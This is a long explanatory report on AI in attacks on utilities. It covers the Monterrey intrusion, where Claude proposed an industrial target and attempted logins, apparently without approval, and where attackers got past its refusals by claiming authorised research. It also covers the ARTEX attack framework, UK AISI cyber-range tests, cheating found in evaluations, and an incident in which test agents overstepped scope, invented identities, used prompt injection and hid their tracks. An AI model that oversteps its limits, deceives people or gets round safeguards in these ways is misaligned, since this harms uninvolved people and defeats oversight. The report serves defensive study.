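In late February 2026, researchers at the company Gambit Security recovered a large set of files from a hacking campaign against Mexican government bodies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that Gambit published a first account on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April. The campaign ran from December 2025 to mid-February, and Gambit counted 195 million identities and tax records among the stolen data. Gambit asked Dragos to help with the part that concerned the Monterrey utility, and Dragos published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

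Accounts of the wider campaign conflict. Most reports count nine affected government agencies, but ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* counts at least ten. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* attributes the campaign to a single attacker, while Live Science describes a small group. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

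The account of the Monterrey intrusion has better support because a second company, Dragos, also examined it. Dragos analysed more than 350 artefacts (files and other traces of the intrusion), most of them attack scripts written by AI. But both companies worked from the same collection, which consists largely of the intruder's own tools, so it is good evidence of what the intruder and the models tried but weaker evidence of what happened on the utility's machines.

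The security company SOCRadar lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 supplier bids among the data exposed at the utility. Such records can show which contractors and equipment a utility uses, so a data theft may also help a later attack on its control systems.

### What the person did and what the models did

The person chose the victims, got into the utility's office network and set the goals. Two commercial AI products then did much of the technical work. The person used Anthropic's Claude through Claude Code, an agent that can write programs and run commands. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, ran and repaired the tools. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sorted the collected data and turned it into structured reports in Spanish.

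Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program whose 49 modules covered tasks such as mapping the network, collecting passwords and moving from one machine to the next. The techniques were all publicly known. When one failed, Claude changed the program and tried again. A second program, for controlling the machines the intruder had taken over, went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to develop such tools from days or weeks to hours. It based this judgement on other intrusions, since nobody can say how fast this intruder would have worked without AI.

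The attackers directed the models during the campaign, sending Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts, according to ThaiCERT. They presented the work as a hunt for software bugs, but Claude flagged their requests for help deleting logs and command histories. SC Media reports that they got past this by writing as if they were doing authorised security research. A model cannot easily verify such a claim, because legitimate testers make many of the same requests.

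### How Claude found the gateway

The person gave Claude a general instruction to gather intelligence across the utility's internal network, and this led to the control systems. Claude worked out which machines it could reach and what they were running. One server hosted an industrial gateway, software that passes data between control equipment and office systems. It also hosted a platform that let staff monitor and control equipment from a web page.

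Claude recognised what the product was for, inferred that it probably sat close to the equipment that ran the water and drainage systems, and rated it a valuable target. An intruder who knew only office systems might have seen just an unfamiliar login page. Dragos found that this intruder had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and had not set out to attack any. Jay Deen, the Dragos analyst who wrote the account, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment".

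Claude probably recognised the gateway because its training data included many of the manuals that manufacturers publish for such products. It also read the maker's documentation during the attack. A specialist in water controls would have recognised the gateway too, but few people who steal government records have that expertise.

Claude made the discovery within hours of gaining access to the office network. Dragos says an intruder working by hand usually takes much longer to map a network and decide what matters in it. *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* allowed months or years for discovery and control in an attack on a complex plant. The Monterrey case suggests that the early part of that period can shrink to less than a day, but it is not evidence about the later part, when an attacker has to learn how a particular plant works.

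### Why the login held

The gateway required a single password. Claude drew up a list that combined the maker's default passwords with others specific to the utility, then tried them automatically in large numbers. None worked, and Dragos saw no later sign that the intruder had entered the control network.

Dragos mentions no other obstacle, so most likely somebody had replaced the default password with one unlike those the intruder had already collected. At the smaller Polish heating plant, a controller still had its default password, which attackers found before going on to stop a turbine. The two outcomes may have differed mainly because of one password. A single password is weak protection between an office network and a water supply, and better segmentation would have kept the login page out of reach of most office machines.

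The intrusion therefore ended within the first of the four steps to physical harm, because the intruder found a way towards the equipment but did not reach it. If a password had worked, the platform might have given the intruder some control, but the third step would have remained. Claude would have needed the utility's own diagrams or screens to learn which of the city's pumps keeps which district from flooding, since product manuals do not contain that information.

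A person with criminal aims started this attack, but Claude proposed the industrial target. Dragos does not say in its public summary whether the person approved the password attempt before it ran. If nobody did, Claude went from surveying the network to attacking a control system without approval. An agent could overstep in the same way even when its user has no hostile purpose.

### Dragos's assessment, and what has happened since

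Dragos concludes that commercial AI tools make control systems more visible to intruders who are already inside an office network, but give them no new industrial techniques. It has not seen real attackers use AI that can autonomously compromise and disrupt infrastructure, and it thinks some public discussion has amplified fear and hype.

Many intruders enter a utility's office network to steal data or demand a ransom, and leave without noticing the control systems. If their tools identify these systems, many more intruders could try to reach them, even if none of them has become more skilled.

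Later events support the claim about techniques. According to NSA, CISA and other agencies, the attackers who used AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers built them from freely available industrial software and aimed them at known flaws and at devices with default or minimal login settings. In an alert of 30 November 2026, CISA also said that AI attack tools in general leave attackers' methods and the flaws they target unchanged, but let them work "at a greater speed and scale", as quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

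The Siemens activity, however, goes beyond visibility. At Monterrey, the AI used office-network techniques to reach a login page in front of the control systems. The Siemens scripts exchange messages directly with the controllers, and the targets include safety controllers. Here AI supplied some of the industrial skill, though specialists already had that skill. Many controllers execute any well-formed command, so an attacker does not need a new technique to misuse them.

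Dragos's point about autonomy now has to be read more narrowly, as a claim about attacks on industrial systems, which is all the company was writing about. No public case of such an attack contradicts it. But since August 2026, attackers have used agents that carry out most of an intrusion after a person has set the goal. The AI models have also changed since January, and newer ones do much better on simulated company networks, so what attackers had not done by the spring is a weak guide to what they could do now.

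The company also argues that prevention alone will become less effective as models improve, and that operators need to monitor their control networks. It sells this kind of monitoring, and prevention worked in the case it describes. The argument is still reasonable, because an attacker who can retry with little effort needs to succeed only once. A burst of failed logins at an industrial gateway is also easy to detect if somebody is watching for it.

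### What ARTEX does

Companies often hire specialists to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. ARTEX automates this work. An operator types a goal in ordinary language, and the program splits it into jobs for several specialised AI agents. The agents use standard security tools to find and exploit flaws in the target, adjusting what they do next based on each result. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator can watch the progress on a dashboard and step in.

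ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and several Chinese models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, reports that Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' machines, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. They are capable and fairly cheap, and the FBI noted a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

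That difference between models is one of degree. Claude objected to some requests in the Mexican campaign, and the attackers overcame the objection with much the same story about security research. Still, arguing with a model takes an attacker some time, and a company that hosts a model can watch for abuse and close accounts. If the attacker runs a downloadable model on their own computers, no outside company sees the requests.

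A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the developer is Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer who denies responsibility for crimes committed with it. According to the FBI, the developer meant the tool for authorised testing and withdrew the code on 8 October, after reports of abuse. Modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition are still in circulation, so the withdrawal did little to prevent misuse.

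Researchers can count ARTEX installations by scanning the internet, as they do with exposed controllers, because many operators leave the dashboard open. The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted a dashboard, of which 1,608 were still publicly reachable in early November. The FBI thinks the real number is probably much higher, since scans miss installations behind firewalls. But a visible dashboard does not reveal its owner's purpose, and IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that the figure does not establish how many installations criminals were using.

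### Break-ins in under three hours

According to the FBI, attackers have used ARTEX since at least August 2026 against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. The FBI does not list the water sector. Its alert names two notable cases. In one, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The other was a compromise at ConnectWise Cloud Backup, an online backup service.

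In some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to a Microsoft figure cited in Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công*. Privileged access is administrator-level control, which often lets an intruder reach most of an organisation's computers. The figure describes the fastest cases, and the FBI does not give a typical time.

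ARTEX is fast but produces a lot of traffic, which may set off alarms. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects such tools to stumble into honeypots and tripwires because they are fast and methodical. Such traps might also work in a plant, since security software at the large Polish heat and power plant stopped a destructive program after noticing changes to decoy files.

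Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, notes in Help Net Security that an alarm may come within seconds, but people can spend an hour deciding whether to shut down a system in use. The decision is harder for a water works or a power station than for an office, because staff may have to switch to manual operation before they cut the connection. Operators could save much of that hour by agreeing in advance who may disconnect which systems, and by practising it. CISA's alert recommends that organisations designate people with the authority to contain an attack.

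Roth also argues that AI agents change which organisations attackers examine closely. Skilled intruders used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, so everybody else faced only automated scans. Agents are cheap enough to search a small organisation's forgotten web pages and old software as thoroughly as a large bank's. If Roth is right, a small town's office network loses much of the protection it had from being of little interest to attackers, as its exposed controllers already have.

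### The way in through weaker suppliers

ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists FBI examples including partner and supplier portals, internal staff tools, old services and connections to other companies' software. ARTEX's agents can also map which organisations trust one another, break into a weaker supplier and use its access to enter a better-protected customer.

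The attackers in the ConnectWise case used a supplier's access in this way. They took over the identities that the backup service's software used to log in to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, then tried them on more than 2,250 customers. The FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access" to that many. IBTimes UK more carefully describes the figure as sign-in attempts, not confirmed breaches. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) quotes a Microsoft statement that gives the same account.

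An integrator that maintains pumps for thirty towns holds working credentials for all of them, much as a backup service with 2,250 customers does. An agent that got into the integrator's office network could find the customer list and passwords, and would probably understand what they were for, as Claude did at Monterrey. Nobody has publicly reported an ARTEX attack on an integrator, but the comparison suggests that a utility with no exposed controllers and a well-run office network could still be vulnerable through its contractor. How many sites one such break-in could affect depends partly on how much the sites differ.

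### What US agencies have confirmed

CISA's alert of 30 November covers ARTEX and four similar tools, which the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks. It is the clearest official statement that attacks using such tools have affected American infrastructure. CISA wrote that it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations. It did not give the number of incidents or identify the victims, according to MeriTalk.

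On 5 December the FBI announced that attackers had run "SI-enabled campaigns" since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order directs agencies to use in place of artificial intelligence. The term is therefore not evidence of how capable the tools were. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

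Neither agency has publicly blamed China, but several companies have blamed Chinese groups. Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to a group it calls Storm-0940 and describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the security company CrowdStrike accused a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, of using ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. Amazon recorded ARTEX activity on its decoy systems and judged, with moderate confidence, that various groups linked to China were responsible. Amazon could not verify the successes that the agents recorded on other systems, so those records should be treated with caution.

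The most serious accusation comes from anonymous US officials. The New York Times reported on 4 December that they increasingly suspected hackers affiliated with China of using ARTEX in recent break-ins at American agencies. The targets included an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. The Agriculture Department has reported a cybersecurity incident, but US agencies have not confirmed that China was involved. China's embassy in Washington said that the country "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities" and objected to the use of cybersecurity to smear it.

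The tool's Chinese developer and the use of Chinese models are weak evidence that an attacker is Chinese, since anyone can download the tool and choose a model. Microsoft has also tracked a group in Cambodia that has used ARTEX for profit against banks and other financial firms since October. The companies' attributions presumably rely on other evidence too, such as the servers an attacker used and its other targets, but the FBI's description of "a variety of malicious cyber actors" fits the public record better than any single culprit.

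### Whether any of the attacks reached control equipment

The Siemens activity is the only one of these cases in which officials say that attackers used AI-written tools on industrial controllers. The attackers used internet scanning services to find controllers that were exposed or poorly separated from other networks. Unlike the Monterrey intruder, they did not have to cross an office network. NSA, CISA and other agencies list reading from and writing to controllers' memory among the techniques used, which would put the attackers at the second step, control of the equipment. Reading the memory also lets attackers study the process and prepare for the third step.

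The agencies have not reported any disruption so far, and the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University describes no confirmed destructive attacks.

On 12 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Iran had used AI, "a Chinese model", in the attack that disrupted refrigeration in French supermarkets. Freedom Bunker reports that he offered no evidence and that Chinese state media denied the claim. The French controls were reachable from the internet, so attackers could have disrupted the refrigeration without AI. If evidence for the claim appears, this would be the first public case in which attackers who used AI reached the fourth step.

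None of the published ARTEX cases went nearly that far. The FBI says the tool automates intrusions from first reconnaissance to data theft, and both of the notable cases in its alert involve ordinary IT. CISA's mention of critical infrastructure organisations is harder to interpret, because American policy applies that term to banks and telephone companies as well as utilities, and an attack on a water company may affect only its email. CISA could know of intrusions that went further and have withheld them, as the FBI withheld the name of the victim whose safety logic the Iranian-affiliated group had altered. Even if it does not, an intruder who gains privileged access at an energy company in three hours has got at least as far as the Monterrey intruder had when Claude began to look around.

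## Tests of AI models on simulated company and plant networks

Researchers can watch an AI agent's whole attack only on a network they control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has built several simulated networks for this purpose, and AI models solved three of them in 2026. Two of these, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, imitate companies and contain only ordinary computers. The third, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial plant, where a model has to deal with control equipment.

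### How AISI runs the tests

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. AISI describes its ranges as networks of machines, services and flaws that experts arrange into a chain, so an attacker has to get through one stage to reach the next. The agent receives a goal and starts with access to the network. Claude also started from inside the network at Monterrey. AISI counts how many steps each model completes and how many attempts reach the end.

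In the spring 2026 tests, each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models were still improving as they approached that limit, so a failure may mean only that the budget was too small.

AISI also sets shorter exercises, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. A range is harder because the model has to combine many such skills across many machines.

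### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first scouting to complete takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

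With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. But in a long chain of steps, a small improvement per step can also greatly increase how often a model finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that completed each step with probability p would finish with probability p³². At 90% per step, it would finish about 3% of the time. It would need about 96.3% per step to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry them, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain how a range can go from unsolved to mostly solved within weeks.

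AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended network, because the test range had no security staff or defensive software and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real network, an attempt that failed halfway might alert the owner and make the next attempt harder.

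These omissions matter less for small utilities than for large companies. A water utility with one to three technical employees may have nobody watching its network at night, so The Last Ones is probably a fair imitation of its office systems, though it does not include the pumps.

### Cooling Tower

The attack in the Cooling Tower range has seven steps and ends in the plant's control systems. None of the models in AISI's first tests got past the third step. Mythos Preview also failed in April, and AISI noted that it got stuck in the IT part of the range, so the failure doesn't show how skilled it is with industrial equipment. An attacker who enters a real plant through the office network meets the obstacles in the same order, so a good defence of that network also protects the equipment behind it.

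In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This required getting from ordinary computers to control equipment and misusing it, without human guidance. The result is consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so it shows that an AI agent can carry out the attack but not how reliably.

The test was still easier than a real plant in some ways. A simulated attack chain must have a way through, whereas the attacker at Monterrey could not get past the login. A simulated plant also lacks the undocumented repairs and odd settings that build up in a real one over 20 years. The test network, like the one in The Last Ones, had no defenders. However, the May result comes from a model that is now more than six months old. Current models would probably do better, at least on the office part, because later models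 have improved on company networks.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, has worked with Anthropic on adversary emulation in a simulated water treatment plant. In adversary emulation, defenders repeat a known attacker's methods against their own systems to see whether their protections work. The laboratory had Claude reconstruct an attack for this purpose, and estimated that it took about three hours instead of the several weeks specialists would need.

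In the water plant exercise, unlike in Cooling Tower, people chose the attack and Claude turned it into working steps. The exercise is therefore evidence that Claude can speed up preparation, but weak evidence that a model would devise such an attack by itself. The time saved is also an estimate, since nobody did the same job without AI for comparison. An attacker with a plan could save time in the same way. For defenders, faster preparation could make regular exercises affordable for plants that now never have one. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, an official case study, describes how the British government is exploring a similar use of AI models to defend its own networks.

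### The trend in time horizons

AISI tracks the pace of progress with a measure called a cyber time horizon. AISI estimates how long each of its shorter exercises would take a human expert, then calculates the length of exercise at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the horizon for software engineering, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

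Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. A 16-minute horizon that doubled every 4.7 months would have grown to only about 40 minutes in the half-year between the releases of Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six exercises that AISI rated at eight hours or more. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

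The estimates have several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on expert guesses for the rest. The longest exercise takes 12 hours, so the set can no longer measure the best models properly. The low token budget also makes models look weaker than they are. But the direction of the trend does not depend on any one model, because leaving out any single earlier model only moves the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

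The exercises cover skills an attacker needs to get through an office network, such as finding flaws in web applications and working out what a program does without its source code. The trend gives little indication of how quickly models are learning to operate a PLC or understand a chemical process.

### Zero Energy

AISI built harder ranges because models had solved both of its earlier ones. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, took five months to build. Despite its name, it simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it contains no energy equipment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it.

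The main difference from The Last Ones is that this network had no deliberately planted attack path. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's NCSC helped review its design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the simulated company's office, management and research divisions had separate systems for accounts and permissions. Administrators worked from a dedicated machine, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and security software ran on the computers. The agent's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

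| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | not applicable | not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

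Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence than three in ten. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time. The result is reliable for this one network, but a different network might have no flaw that the model could find.

The models also used methods that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, ran experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. This is relevant to industrial equipment, much of which is obscure and poorly documented, because an agent that can experiment depends less on manuals. But experimenting on a running plant is riskier than experimenting on an office server, since a wrong guess can stop a pump and alert the staff.

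Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. A model can meet that definition by devising and carrying out new strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal. Both Astra models did this on Zero Energy, but only in a simulation.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, reports a less sudden improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On challenges involving real software and hardware, it rose from 17% to 39% for those rated hard, and neither model solved any rated elite. The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100% between the same two models, roughly as expected when an attack depends on completing a long chain of steps.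 Pass-or-fail results on a single range are therefore a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

### The setup error

AISI intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router in the range let them reach protected internal services directly. The models had no passwords, but AISI says they in effect began from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an earlier attack had already succeeded.

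For an ordinary company, this error weakens the result only somewhat, because attackers often get a first foothold through a deceptive email or a stolen password. It matters more for a utility, because the error removed the boundary between the simulated office and control networks, which is often a utility's main protection. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of what an agent can do after separation fails, but almost no evidence of whether it could get past working separation. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test starting points both outside and inside the network.

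Other features of the range made it easier than some real networks. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates issued since September 2026. The network was small, with no old systems and no real users.

It is less clear which way the absence of users biases the result. Users may notice a computer behaving strangely, but they also open malicious attachments, as employees of the Ukrainian electricity companies did in 2015. AISI also notes that few organisations now operate entirely without cloud services. That criticism applies less to plants, since many control rooms still depend on servers in the building.

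NCSC considered these limits and still found the result alarming. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, writes that the progress of AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He says, however, that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

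### What happens when somebody is watching

Zero Energy had automatic security software but no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to alarms, so NCSC does not consider the result evidence that a model could evade a capable team. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, which would give such a team more than a full working day to notice the intruder. The fastest run took about five hours, so an attack that began at midnight could have finished before the morning shift.

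*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Fudan University in China that gives some idea of how agents cope with defences. The test uses eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, and 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. Some of the networks include honeypots, antivirus software or a monitoring operator that reacts to suspicious behaviour. The test covers two stages of an attack separately. In the first, the agent looks for flaws in a web application from outside. In the second, it starts with an entry point and tries to take over more of the internal network.

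The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the internal ones. With more concrete hints, the rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. An attacker who has stolen a utility's network diagrams or supplier records could give an agent some of the same help.

The agents altered their attack code to get past security software, and they found flaws that nobody had planted, including previously unknown ones in popular programs. But they also triggered honeypots, so a defender with a few well-placed traps would have caught some of them. They left other warning signs, lost track of long attacks and got inconsistent results when they repeated a task.

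The findings of Liu and colleagues probably understate what the best systems can do now, because they were published in June 2026, before the GPT-6 models appeared. The results also cannot be compared with GPT-5.5's 3 in 10 on The Last Ones, because AISI counts attempts that reach the end of one long chain, while Liu and colleagues count the share of separate tasks solved. Their networks contain more machines without flaws, and the agent often has to pass through one machine to see the next, which makes it harder to find a target worth attacking.

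Anyone can download the Fudan test and check the results, which is not true of AISI's ranges. But because the test is public, developers might include the answers in a future model's training data, and the model would then score well without being more capable.

### Safeguards and shortcuts

Companies train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks, but AISI turned off the cyber safeguards of all three OpenAI models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore says that the results do not show how the models perform with the safeguards on, as in the public versions.

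The safeguards make misuse harder but do not fully prevent it. In its own tests with prompts designed to trick a model into helping, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, or all but about one in twelve, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eight attempts would give an attacker a roughly even chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, but they are not, and OpenAI may close the account first. A long attack also needs many such requests to succeed. The tests with safeguards off are most relevant to models that anyone can download and run without supervision. NCSC expects models of comparable ability to become available in that form during 2027.

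AISI also has to check that a success is genuine. In July 2026 it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On a range, an agent might exploit a mistake in the simulation that no real network would have, and its score would overstate its skill. The router error on Zero Energy shows that such mistakes can occur even in a network that specialists reviewed.

An agent may also leave the simulation. That same month, according to AISI, agents in 10 of 122 runs of its cyber tests took actions beyond the limits of the test. None of the Zero Energy runs had internet access.

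### How far the tests go towards physical harm

The tests give the strongest evidence on the first of the four steps, reaching the equipment, when the agent starts inside an office network. The Last Ones and Zero Energy both end with the agent in control of ordinary computers, from which it could look for a route to the plant. The evidence is weaker for breaking in from outside, since the best system solved only about a sixth of the web tasks in the Fudan test. Only Cooling Tower includes crossing from the office to the plant. However, an agent would need none of these skills to reach a controller connected directly to the internet.

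Cooling Tower is also the only one of these ranges that tests the second step, gaining control of the equipment. The lack of other tests matters less because many real controllers carry out any well-formed command. The attackers' use of AI to write scripts for Siemens controllers is better evidence that AI can help with this step than a test on another simulated office network would be.

A single simulated plant is a narrow test of the third step, knowing the process well enough to misuse it, because an agent may pass by recognising a standard arrangement of pumps and valves similar to examples in its training data. Researchers could test understanding more directly by giving an agent several plants with different layouts, some with misleading labels, and asking it to predict the effect of changing one setting. They could then compare its predictions with those of process engineers.

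The fourth step, causing an effect that safety systems and staff do not quickly undo, remains the least tested. A run on a range ends when the agent reaches its goal, but staff at a real plant would start responding at that point or earlier. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant and in Braham quickly reversed the effects of the attacks. None of AISI's ranges includes operators who can run the process by hand.

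To test this step, researchers would need real equipment with its own safety system, and trained operators who do not know when the attack will come. They would also need to measure how long the disruption lasted and whether anything broke. An agent that can stop the process might still fail the test, because staff could restart it within minutes. It might also do better than expected if it falsified the display, as the Iranian-affiliated attackers did in 2026, and the operators did not realise for hours that anything was wrong.

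## AI agents with network access and no hostile user

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet, although their task was to attack a simulated network. The agents mainly targeted an open-source software project and its maintainers, and did not attack any infrastructure. The incident still matters to power companies and water utilities because some now connect AI systems to their own networks, where an agent could cause damage while trying to do its job.

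### A test that reached real people

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times across the two ranges, asking each agent to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents worked inside virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

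In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to approved organisations, took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often a fresh agent would behave this way. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent in one long sequence. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

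In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or a supplier they already trust. It researched the maintainers of the open-source project and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people malicious files and used prompt injection, planting instructions where it expected other people's AI coding assistants to read them.

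According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model mistook two developers unconnected with the test for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records. An agent working for a utility could make a similar mistake. On a private mobile network like the one the attackers crossed in Poland, another customer's controller may respond like the utility's own, and an agent looking for a fault might try to repair the wrong one.

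Also in July, OpenAI models under test reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and accessed some internal data and credentials (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

### Why the agents overstepped

AISI thinks the agents acted as they did to complete the task. The challenge was hard, and in several runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

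The agents had also not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI writes that such instructions had not clearly been necessary with earlier models, whose training was supposed to make them behave acceptably by default.

Outside experts disagree about how much the agents' behaviour reveals about the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident, and sees deliberate misuse as the more immediate danger. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, puts more weight on the fact that agents from several developers chose unauthorised routes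 when those routes looked useful. He argues that the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this and still have not managed it.

Mitchell is right that AISI's choices made the incident possible, since the agents could not have contacted the maintainers without internet access. But clearer instructions would probably have reduced the problem without ending it. In a later simulation, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets after AISI told it which parts of the environment were in scope, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

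### Whether the agents believed it was only a test

The agents may have thought the people they contacted were characters in the exercise. AISI could not settle this in August and called the evidence mixed. If the agents did think so, the incident would reveal little about how an agent behaves when it knows the consequences are real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the question for AISI by replaying the supply-chain attack. When the record of an agent's work grows too long, the surrounding software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

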